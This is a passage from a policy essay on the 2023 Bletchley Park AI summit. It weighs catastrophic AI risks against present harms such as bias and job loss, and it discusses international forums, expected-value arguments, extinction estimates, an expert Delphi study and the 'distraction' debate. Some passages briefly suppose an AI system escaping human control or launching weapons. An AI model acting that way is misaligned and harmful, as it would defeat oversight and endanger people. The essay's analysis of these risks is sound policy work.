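During the summit, Sunak posted that the threat of AI "does not respect borders" and that "no country can do this alone" (Newswav, *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models*, 2023). This is mostly true of the risks on the agenda. A pathogen released in one country could reach the rest, and anyone can run an openly published model anywhere. A government that tests every model made at home is still exposed to models made abroad.

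It is less clear how many governments have to cooperate. A few companies, most of them American, built the frontier models of 2023, so the US government could have addressed much of the problem alone. Most of the other countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration had a stake in the outcome but little power over it. Their stake is a good reason to invite them, but it doesn't show that the problem couldn't be solved without them.

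British ministers still use this premise, now to argue against a national law. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that no single country could pass a law to regulate frontier AI. He feared that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it took a legal step (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, thinks Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

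The government's plans partly support Byrne. In October it proposed adding a clause to a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their products wherever the companies are based, as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Parliament can clearly pass such a law, but a developer might leave the British market rather than comply.

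### The comparison with environmental diplomacy

World leaders meet every year to discuss climate change, while national and local governments deal with litter, noise and most dirty rivers. Few people conclude from this that world leaders think clean water is trivial. Greenhouse gases warm the whole planet wherever someone emits them, so a country gains little by cutting its own emissions unless others do the same, whereas a town that cleans up its river gets most of the benefit itself. On this comparison, an AI-designed pathogen is like greenhouse gases. A biased hiring tool is like a polluted river, because the country where employers use the tool can ban it.

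The comparison works well when the people responsible for a harm and the people who suffer it live under the same government. The Department for Work and Pensions chose its own fraud model and threshold for referring claimants, and Parliament could change both without any other country's agreement.

It works less well when part of the cause lies abroad. Suppose a firm in California trains a model mostly on text from rich countries, pays people in Kenya to label the data, and sells access to a bank in Brazil that uses the model to assess loans. Brazil can punish the bank for discriminating but can't easily inspect the training data. If Kenya improves conditions for the labellers, the firm may move the work to a cheaper country. And if Britain is afraid to impose duties on foreign developers, countries with smaller markets have even more reason to be.

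Global inequality fits the comparison worst. A government can tax the people who gain from AI and help those who lose, but only if the gains arise within its reach. A country that buys all its AI from foreign companies has much less to tax, so sharing the gains more widely would take an international agreement. Climate summits address a similar problem internationally, and how much rich countries should pay poor ones is one of their central disputes. If the Bletchley Park summit had followed that example, inequality between countries would have been one of its main subjects.

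Climate summits can also leave out the wildlife trade, or acid rain in Europe and North America, because those problems have had their own treaties for decades, with members, staff and rules in force. The comparison would justify the AI summit's agenda only if bias, misinformation and job loss had something similar.

### The missing forum, the time limit and China

CSIS largely accepted that the summit filled a gap, since existing international discussions were mostly about other aspects of AI or among advanced economies. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process complicates this claim because it covered companies that develop advanced AI, a subject very close to the summit's. Japan launched the process in 2023 during its G7 presidency, and the G7 published the resulting code of conduct two days before delegates arrived at Bletchley Park. But the G7 does not include China, and there was no other meeting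 on frontier AI that did. The claim that a forum was missing therefore depends on whether there was a good case for inviting China.

Sunak was proud of reaching an agreement with China. He said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that some people had told him not to invite China and others that he would never get an agreement with it, and that "both were wrong". The achievement was real but limited. The declaration imposes no legal duties, and China was not part of the more practical agreement on testing models before release, which was between AI companies and what Sunak called "like-minded governments".

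China's attendance may explain why officials left out misuse by governments, but it doesn't explain why they set aside bias and job loss either. China signed a declaration that lists human rights, fairness and bias mitigation. Signing committed it to little, and it might well have refused a binding text on human rights, but a session on automated hiring or on clerks losing work to software would hardly have kept it away.

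The time limit is an even weaker explanation for the choice of topics. The UK government wanted a "small and focused discussion", which is reasonable for a two-day meeting. But a meeting about automated decisions on jobs and benefits would have been just as focused, so the need for focus justifies a narrow agenda but not this particular one. Sunak said in his closing speech that participants had analysed evidence on "everything from social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of control. This overstated the range, since only one of the eight roundtables was mainly about society, but that roundtable shows that the schedule had some room for social harms.

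### What happened to the other forums

The scope document named four international processes and the British white paper as places where work on other risks was going on. Three years later, all five still exist in some form.

| Process | What it covers | Is it binding? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | AI in general, including fairness, privacy and changes in work | No | Principles in effect since 2019 |
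| Global Partnership on AI | Research and policy advice | No | Active, with support from OECD staff |
| Council of Europe convention | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, for parties, once in force | Not in force |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | How developers of advanced AI manage risks | No | Active, through voluntary reports |
| British white paper | AI in every sector, through existing regulators | Its principles are not, but existing laws are | Still the basis of policy, without an AI act |

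The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, has the broadest approach of the four international bodies. Governments that adopted its AI Principles agreed that AI should respect human rights, fairness and privacy, and that governments should help workers through changes in the labour market. But the principles are recommendations, so a person who loses a job or is refused a loan cannot enforce them.

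The Global Partnership on AI had an expert group on the future of work in 2023, so officials had reason to mention the partnership when discussing automation. It has since become part of the OECD's work on AI. According to the OECD, the priorities its ministers have highlighted include tracking national policies, collecting data on computing capacity and investment, and studying AI agents. This information may help governments regulate, but it does not protect anyone until they do so.

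#### The Council of Europe convention

The convention is the only one of the international processes that could create legal duties. The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the European Union, was still negotiating it at the time of the summit. Countries that join must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These duties clearly cover discrimination, and the protection of democratic processes covers some misinformation, but the convention is not about mass automation.

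Britain, the United States and the European Union signed the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The Council's secretary general hoped that ratifications would follow quickly, Eunews reported, but the first took twenty months. The convention's entry in the Dutch government's treaty register, on Overheid.nl, lists 21 signatures and one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026.

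The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* requires five ratifications, including three by member states of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The European Union's ratification counts toward the five, but the EU is not a member state of the Council, so at least four more countries must ratify, including three members. If they did so on 15 December 2026, the convention would apply from 1 April 2027.

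Even then, it might do little for someone treated unfairly by a private employer or lender. Each party must address the risks from private companies, but can choose to apply the convention's main obligations to them or take other measures. Norway has promised to apply the obligations, the European Union will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The register contains no declaration from Britain.

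#### The Hiroshima Process

The G7's process has been more active, but mostly on the summit's subject. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process* describes its code of conduct as voluntary guidance for developers of advanced AI, with general principles instead of specific requirements. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to report on how they follow the code. The first round produced 25 reports, according to OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and the total was still 25 on 4 May 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*.

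An OECD analysis of these reports found that many developers were using more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model fail (summarised in EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*). Testers can look for bias this way, but not for harms that depend on how an organisation uses the model.

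In May 2026 the OECD (2026) introduced a simpler version of the framework, intended partly for smaller firms, and more than 50 organisations promised to submit reports. They included OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, but also the operator of the Paris metro and a preparatory school. Anthropic, which had taken part in the first round, was not on the list. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD has emphasised that listing an organisation is not an endorsement.

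#### The white paper's programme

Britain still leaves most AI regulation to existing regulators, as the white paper proposed. At least 13 of them have responsibilities for AI, but none deals only with AI. In February 2026, regulators told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that they needed more money and closer cooperation. They warned that legal powers alone would not be enough, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026).

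The government replies that existing law already protects people. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the technology department in March, cited the Human Rights Act as one way Britain meets its obligations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026). Critics sometimes underrate this reply, since an employer that discriminates by race or sex breaks the Equality Act whether a manager or a computer program rejects the applicant. But the Human Rights Act mainly binds public bodies, and both laws are hard to use if people don't know that software affected their case, as with the welfare department's fraud model.

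The joint committee was not persuaded and concluded on 14 September 2026 that Britain needed an AI bill to protect human rights, but the government made no commitments by its deadline to respond, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

Labour's 2024 manifesto pledged binding rules for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). In evidence published by UK Parliament in October 2025, a witness complained that the government had described the scope of its promised AI bill as "tomorrow’s models, not today’s". The May 2026 programme for Parliament left that bill out. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026), it did include a bill that would temporarily relax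 existing rules so that companies can test new AI products.

Ministers have since become more active, mainly on the risks chosen at the summit. In October Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told MPs about independent testing of advanced models, stronger cyber defences and plans for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He also mentioned fraud and humiliation with deepfakes, but not discrimination or job loss. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he had already said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

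### If the division of labour was only partly carried out

Officials overstated their case, even given what they knew in 2023. The convention was a draft, the Hiroshima code was new, and the white paper was seven months old and contained no plan for job loss. The scope document accurately described the international processes as "underway", but they could still take years to protect anyone. The division of labour was most credible for discrimination, where national laws already applied. It was weaker for misinformation and weakest for mass automation, for which the only international commitment was a recommendation.

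This doesn't prove that the summit should have had a different agenda. If delegates had spent both days on bias and automation, they would probably have produced another declaration without legal force. Britain has no dedicated law for frontier AI either, and Reynolds doesn't want one that makes testing compulsory. But frontier AI does have a public institute with more than 100 technical specialists and access to some models before their release, while the regulators responsible for everyday harms are asking for money.

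The argument justified giving misuse and loss of control their own meeting, because these risks cross borders and no other forum had brought China and the United States together to discuss them, but it did not justify treating the other harms as settled. An organiser who leaves out a subject because someone else is handling it should check later whether they are. For each harm it set aside, the British government could have named a responsible body, given it enough money and legal power, and set a date for it to report to a later summit. Without such checks, the same list of forums is a much weaker reason to leave those harms out again.

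## Weighing uncertain catastrophes against present harms

When catastrophic risks and present harms need the same money, staff or time in Parliament, a government has to decide which matters more. The usual argument for putting catastrophe first compares policies by their expected value:

Expected benefit = change in probability × number of people affected × benefit to each person

A tiny reduction in the probability of a catastrophe can outweigh a guaranteed benefit if enough people are at risk. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses this reasoning to defend work on AI safety by mathematicians like himself. He writes that if they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He admits that he doesn't know how worried he ought to be.

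Two invented policies illustrate the comparison. The first cuts the risk of human extinction from 3% to 2.9%. With about 8 billion people alive, it saves 8 million expected lives (0.1% of 8 billion). This figure is an average, since the policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone and otherwise makes no difference. The second policy is certain to spare 200,000 people a wrongful loss of income, perhaps by replacing a faulty fraud model.

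To compare the two policies, an official has to decide how bad a death is relative to a wrongful loss of income. If a death is 100 times as bad, the income policy is worth as much as saving 2,000 lives, and the extinction policy does 4,000 times as much good. Even if the two harms were equally bad, the extinction policy would still do 40 times as much good.

### How much a policy changes the risk

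This result depends on the 0.1 percentage points. The table keeps everything else the same and changes only that figure.

| Effect on extinction risk | Expected lives saved | Compared with the income policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cut of 1 in 1,000 (0.1 points) | 8,000,000 | 4,000 times as good |
| Cut of 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 40 times as good |
| Cut of 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 4 times as good |
| Cut of 1 in 4 million | 2,000 | Equally good |
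| Cut of 1 in 10 million | 800 | Less than half as good |
| Rise of 1 in 100,000 | −80,000 | Worse than doing nothing |

A safety policy could raise the risk of catastrophe if, for example, strict testing rules pushed developers to a country with weaker controls. Officials can count how many claimants a better fraud model spares from being wrongly flagged, but they can't compare how often humanity survives with and without a testing law, so they rarely know whether such a law raises or lowers the risk.

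Shulman and Thornley give the most careful defence of a figure like 0.1 in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They consider a package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit comes later, they discount it at 7% a year and get $646 billion, still well above the cost.

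On these assumptions, the package would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.06 points. Shulman and Thornley support their 0.1-point estimate with a thought experiment. They imagine a large set of worlds that differ in whatever people are uncertain about today, and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in 1,000. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but acknowledge that a full defence would need more detail. The estimate is also weak evidence about AI policy by itself, since AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost. That $10 billion would break even if it cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000. This seems a modest requirement, but nobody has shown that the spending would meet it.

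This case for prevention counts only people living now or soon. Counting all future generations would make extinction vastly worse, but Shulman and Thornley advise governments not to base policy on that calculation. They argue that doing so would justify extreme sacrifices, including cuts to pensions and medical care, for minuscule reductions in risk, and that voters would reject such sacrifices.

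*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person. Jones also points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. But the value of a policy depends on how much of the risk it removes. Removing the whole 1% risk would be worth $100,000 per person, while removing a tenth of it would be worth $10,000.

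### A low bar for taking a risk seriously

The philosopher Huw Price makes an argument that needs much less precision. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) responds to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had affected the seals in its booster rockets. The day before, engineers at the company that supplied the seals had argued for hours that launching was too dangerous, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For a technology that might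 end the human species, Price suggests a standard closer to that of commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights.

Price concludes that the two sides of the debate have different burdens of proof. A reasonable case that extinction risk might be real is enough to justify investigating it, but setting it aside requires being almost certain that it isn't. The standard of evidence depends on which mistake is worse. A hospital emergency department accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

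One worry is that this principle would let anyone block anything by describing a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Price replies that the problem doesn't arise here because experts' probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. He accepts that these estimates are rough and contested, but says this is normal in risk management, where doing nothing is also a choice.

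Price is right that governments should investigate even unlikely catastrophes. Britain's £100 million taskforce was cheap compared with the value of even a very small chance of preventing one, and refusing to investigate would have required extraordinary confidence that the risk was negligible. But the case for investigating a risk doesn't establish how much to spend on reducing it, or that a ministry should move staff away from enforcing equality law. Remedies that could do serious harm also need more evidence than an investigation does. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI could lead to many deaths if it delayed medical treatments and the danger turned out to be unreal. Price himself wants governments to deal with both immediate and long-term risks.

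### Estimates from 1% to 99.99%

The best-known attempt to measure extinction risk was a forecasting tournament held from June to October 2022. The participants were experts on various threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the experts' estimate of roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at only 1%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

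Estimates by individuals vary much more. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, TIME, 2026). The table adds figures from two 2026 Axios articles, *Here's how AI could kill us all* and *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

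| Source of the estimate | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | 1% | Extinction from any cause by 2100 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | About 3% | Extinction from AI this century |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | "Doom" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of AI |
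| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" |

Some of the spread in estimates comes from the wording. Axios notes that "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control to others. But much of the disagreement is real. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tournament's experts and superforecasters debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither group changed the other's views much.

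The estimates are also unstable. Shulman and Thornley mention an earlier survey in which machine-learning researchers' answers varied implausibly with minor changes to the questions. Ezra Karger, who led the tournament, warned in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", so the figures could be too high or too low. On the tournament's short-term questions, participants, especially the superforecasters, underestimated progress in AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' low figures less, although someone can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right about how dangerous it is. The incidents at OpenAI in 2026 are a reason to raise an estimate, but they don't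 show by how much.

Irving writes that he is "not claiming precision" and offers 50% as a sign that fundamental questions remain open. He doesn't expect researchers to settle them until it is too late to change course, so he wants governments to pause AI development now. Scientific American published an article by researchers who were "skeptical of the value of predictions like these for policymaking". They worked instead with a testable hypothesis, and disproving it would mean that AI might pose a real extinction risk. This approach is probably more useful to a government than a percentage, because an account of how extinction could happen suggests ways to prevent it.

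Disagreement over the level of risk also matters less than uncertainty about how much a policy would reduce it. A policy that removes one-hundredth of the risk would save 2.4 million expected lives if the risk is 3%, as the tournament estimated, and 40 million if it is 50%, as Irving estimated. Both figures are far above the income policy's 2,000. The benefit is about 17 times larger under Irving's estimate, but it varies far more depending on whether the policy removes a hundredth of the risk, a millionth or none.

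### What exactly is the hazard?

Sebastian Benthall, who works on software for modelling institutions and AI agents, thinks people who warn about extinction often don't say what would cause it. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula in which risk is hazard × exposure × vulnerability. The exposure is clear, since everyone's life is at stake, but "AI" is too vague to be a hazard. If someone uses a chatbot to design a virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and if a rogue system launches nuclear weapons, it is the weapons.

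Benthall argues that if such a virus is possible at all, people might eventually make it without AI, so AI may only make this happen sooner. In that case, a government that feared the virus would invest in public health and in rules against making it with any tools. He supports regulating AI but thinks the debate neglects these other defences.

His argument works well for misuse, although bringing a danger forward by twenty years is much worse than by one, since defences take time to build. It works less well for loss of control, where the AI system would itself be the hazard. Benthall replies that people would still need to study how vulnerable humanity is, including whether they could cut off the system's energy or spare parts.

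Some policies avoid much of this problem because their benefits exceed their costs even without any forecast about AI. Shulman and Thornley use an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If pandemics that bad happen about once a century, lowering the annual risk from 1% to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year. They expect their proposed pandemic measures to cost less than that and probably to lower the risk by more. Those measures, which include vaccines and early-warning systems, would also help against a virus designed with AI, but not against an AI system that people could not switch off.

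### The worst-off, and harms already being done

An expected-value calculation adds up benefits regardless of who receives them. Many philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, so preventing a loss to a poor claimant should count for more than preventing an equal loss to a rich one. In the example, officials would have to multiply the value of the income policy by more than 4,000 to make it the better choice. But if the extinction policy cut the risk by only one in a million, multiplying by five would be enough.

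Giving priority to the worst-off doesn't clearly favour present harms, however, because an extinction would kill the poorest people too. It makes more difference if officials compare people one at a time instead of adding up benefits. Each of the 200,000 claimants faces a certain loss, while the extinction policy lowers each person's risk of death by only one in 1,000. On Jones's figures, that reduction is worth $10,000 to an American, more than many wrongly refused benefits, so the comparison is fairly close. However, it relies on a value of life based largely on what people will pay for safety, and poor people can pay less.

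A different objection is that governments have a special duty to stop harms they are causing. If the Department for Work and Pensions found that its fraud model was treating older claimants unfairly, it could not justify leaving the model unchanged because the money needed to fix it would save more expected lives in pandemic research. Most people think the same about individuals, who may not cheat a neighbour to raise money for a hospital.

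This duty is a better reason to act on present injustices than the claim that they are larger than catastrophes, because it doesn't depend on their size. It applies most clearly to the state's own actions. When a private employer discriminates, the state has a duty to protect the applicant, but it also has a duty to protect people from biological attacks, and these two duties can compete. A duty to address injustice also gives a government less reason to prioritise job losses that involve no wrongdoing.

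Exposing people to danger can be wrong even if nobody is hurt. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points to the crimes of reckless driving and reckless endangerment. If Hubinger's estimate is anywhere near correct, companies that race to build more powerful AI, and governments that let them, may already be wronging everyone they put at risk.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In a study published in June 2026, Saeri and colleagues put catastrophic and social harms on the same scale. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

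The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to society, such as a global collapse of democracy. Experts did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", with cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations.

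Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. They expected mitigation to reduce the average severity of every risk, but still gave each of the 24 at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
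| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" are races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems. Two other risks, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), also stayed above 10% with mitigation. The Bletchley Park summit had mostly left aside three of the five most persistent risks, and the experts rated those three about as likely to become catastrophic as the summit's main subjects.

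The experts' explanations were mainly about economic and political power. One wrote that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which makes concentrated power hard to reverse by technical means. When all the experts chose up to three risks that most concerned them, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% included power centralisation, and no risk came close to a majority.

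These results count against the idea that only the narrow framing deals with catastrophes. They are much weaker evidence that inequality is as dangerous as an engineered pandemic, because the study's scale puts very different losses in the same category. If 2 million workers each lost $50,000 in pay, the $100 billion total could count as catastrophic. At the American value of $10 million per life, that is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the million deaths needed to qualify. Human extinction is also in this category, although it would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the minimum. Experts may have had lost income in mind for one risk and mass death for another, and the percentages don't distinguish the two.

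Saeri and colleagues discuss this problem. In a trial of the survey, they set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already caused more damage than that each year. The next level down still stops at $10 billion, so the change left a loss of $50 billion without a category. They also concede that "authoritarian lock-in" might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

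The percentages are averages of the panel's beliefs, not measured frequencies. The panel members specialise in AI risks and may worry about them more than other experts do, and 79% of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America. Different people also rated different risks, with 120 reporting expertise in dangerous capabilities but only 66 in inequality and unemployment. A difference of one percentage point between two such groups means little. Even under business as usual, the uncertainty ranges for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and power centralisation (12.1% to 24.8%) mostly overlap.

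Present harms were also hard to estimate, because the number of people already being harmed can differ from the number a new policy would save. One expert gave the example of a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, so that they miss out on transplants and more of them die waiting. The expert asked whether to count all of those deaths or to compare the formula with the likely alternative, an expensive blood test that the same patients might not get.

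A government could also draw opposite conclusions from the same figures. It could prioritise inequality and concentrated power because so much of the risk remains after mitigation. Or it could prioritise dangerous capabilities because a policy's expected value depends on how far it lowers the risk. Mitigation lowers the estimated risk from dangerous capabilities by about 10 points, compared with 7 for power centralisation. Neither conclusion is reliable, because the survey described mitigation so briefly that experts may have imagined quite different policies, and it didn't ask them which measures would work or what they would cost.

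## Does attention to catastrophe distract from present harms?

According to the distraction argument, attention to existential risk takes attention or resources away from present harms. This is a causal claim that can be tested, but most of the people who made it in 2023 offered no evidence for it.

### From the *Nature* editorial to Ethan Mollick

The argument spread in the weeks after Geoffrey Hinton left Google. In May 2023 Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, asked readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on today's problems. In June the editors of *Nature* published the best-known version of the argument, concluding that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Price and Connelly (2023) quote this conclusion in *Nature and the Machines*, a reply written the following month.

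*Nature*'s editors objected to talk of doomsday for two main reasons. They thought it encouraged countries to race to build AI, which brought investment to technology companies and weakened calls for regulation. They also thought it let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate, a complaint similar to the capture argument.

Some people who warned of extinction played down other harms. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026, written with Serena Oduro) quotes two examples from 2023. When an interviewer asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Both men were ranking the harms, and their remarks don't show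 that anyone stopped working on surveillance or bias.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a milder version of the claim in November 2026. He told Mills (2026), in *Wharton's Mollick*, that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but that the focus on existential risk was "stealing all the attention". He wanted policies that encourage employers to use AI to help workers rather than replace them, and feared that panic about extinction would leave no room to discuss anything else. Mollick accepts that the danger may be real, so evidence that AI is getting more dangerous doesn't refute his claim.

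Calling something a distraction also implies that paying attention to it is a mistake. Nobody calls a fire alarm a distraction from a meeting if the building is on fire. Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and collected data on the claim in 2023, came to think that the dispute was mostly about the size of the risks and would end if people agreed on it. He is right about people who think extinction from AI is impossible. But people who take both kinds of harm seriously, as Mollick does, still need to know whether working on one reduces work on the other.

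The claim that attention to catastrophe distracts from present harms has three versions. People who hear about extinction may worry less about bias or job loss. Funders and researchers may move from present harms to catastrophes. Officials may spend time on frontier AI that they would otherwise have spent on discrimination or employment. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, the public may worry mainly about jobs while the government works mainly on biological weapons.

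### Four alleged effects

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six co-authors reconstruct the argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. On their account, critics believe that talk of existential risk has four effects that distract from the harms AI causes today. Swoboda and his co-authors ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

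| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes | No evidence that it does | Not necessarily, since money can support work on both kinds of harm |
| Executives dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation | Partly, but many others take part | Probably not, since they were already powerful | Calls for self-regulation could |
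| Companies frame public discussion around future risks | Little evidence | Probably not | To some extent, if they play down current harms |
| Political leaders aim laws at future AI | Mostly not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

Their answer on investment is convincing. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT explains this growth more simply than warnings about extinction do. ChatGPT came out months before extinction became a major political topic. Warnings may still have added to the hype, since a product that might overpower humanity sounds impressive, but nobody has shown how much.

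Swoboda and his co-authors have thinner evidence on corporate framing. They cite Google's response in February 2024, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. This shows how a company reacted to a scandal, but not what it prefers to talk about the rest of the time. They also cite whistleblowers who alleged that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about risks, but a company could do that and still prefer to discuss the distant future in public.

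AI companies' published plans for handling dangerous capabilities are better evidence, and they support the critics more. According to Silva, the plans mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most have no threshold for racial discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. A company without such a threshold may have other policies against discrimination, but its plan shows which harms it has promised to act on in its most prominent safety commitments.

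On legislation, Swoboda and his co-authors rely on American examples. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised models. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. But Newsom signed a law on frontier AI in September 2025, and Britain's promised AI bill was meant to cover future models, so we can no longer safely conclude that political leaders are ignoring future AI when they write laws. However, a law on future AI distracts from present harms only if it replaces a law that addresses them, and Newsom has signed both kinds.

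Even if none of the four effects were real, the distraction argument could still be true, because attention to catastrophe might displace other concerns more directly. Blake Richards and three co-authors suggested how in a July 2023 essay. People and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so a new topic can crowd out an old one even without hype or the involvement of executives. Swoboda and colleagues reply that one concern can also draw attention to another. They accept that some distraction is possible because, for example, removing bias and toxic material from training data may do little to reduce existential risk.

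One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. His affiliation is a reason to look carefully at their choice of examples, which mostly support their conclusion. It doesn't make their reasoning wrong, and anyone can check that reasoning.

### Public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

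Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. A second read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

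All participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. In the first experiment they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up two things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely an outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three measures.

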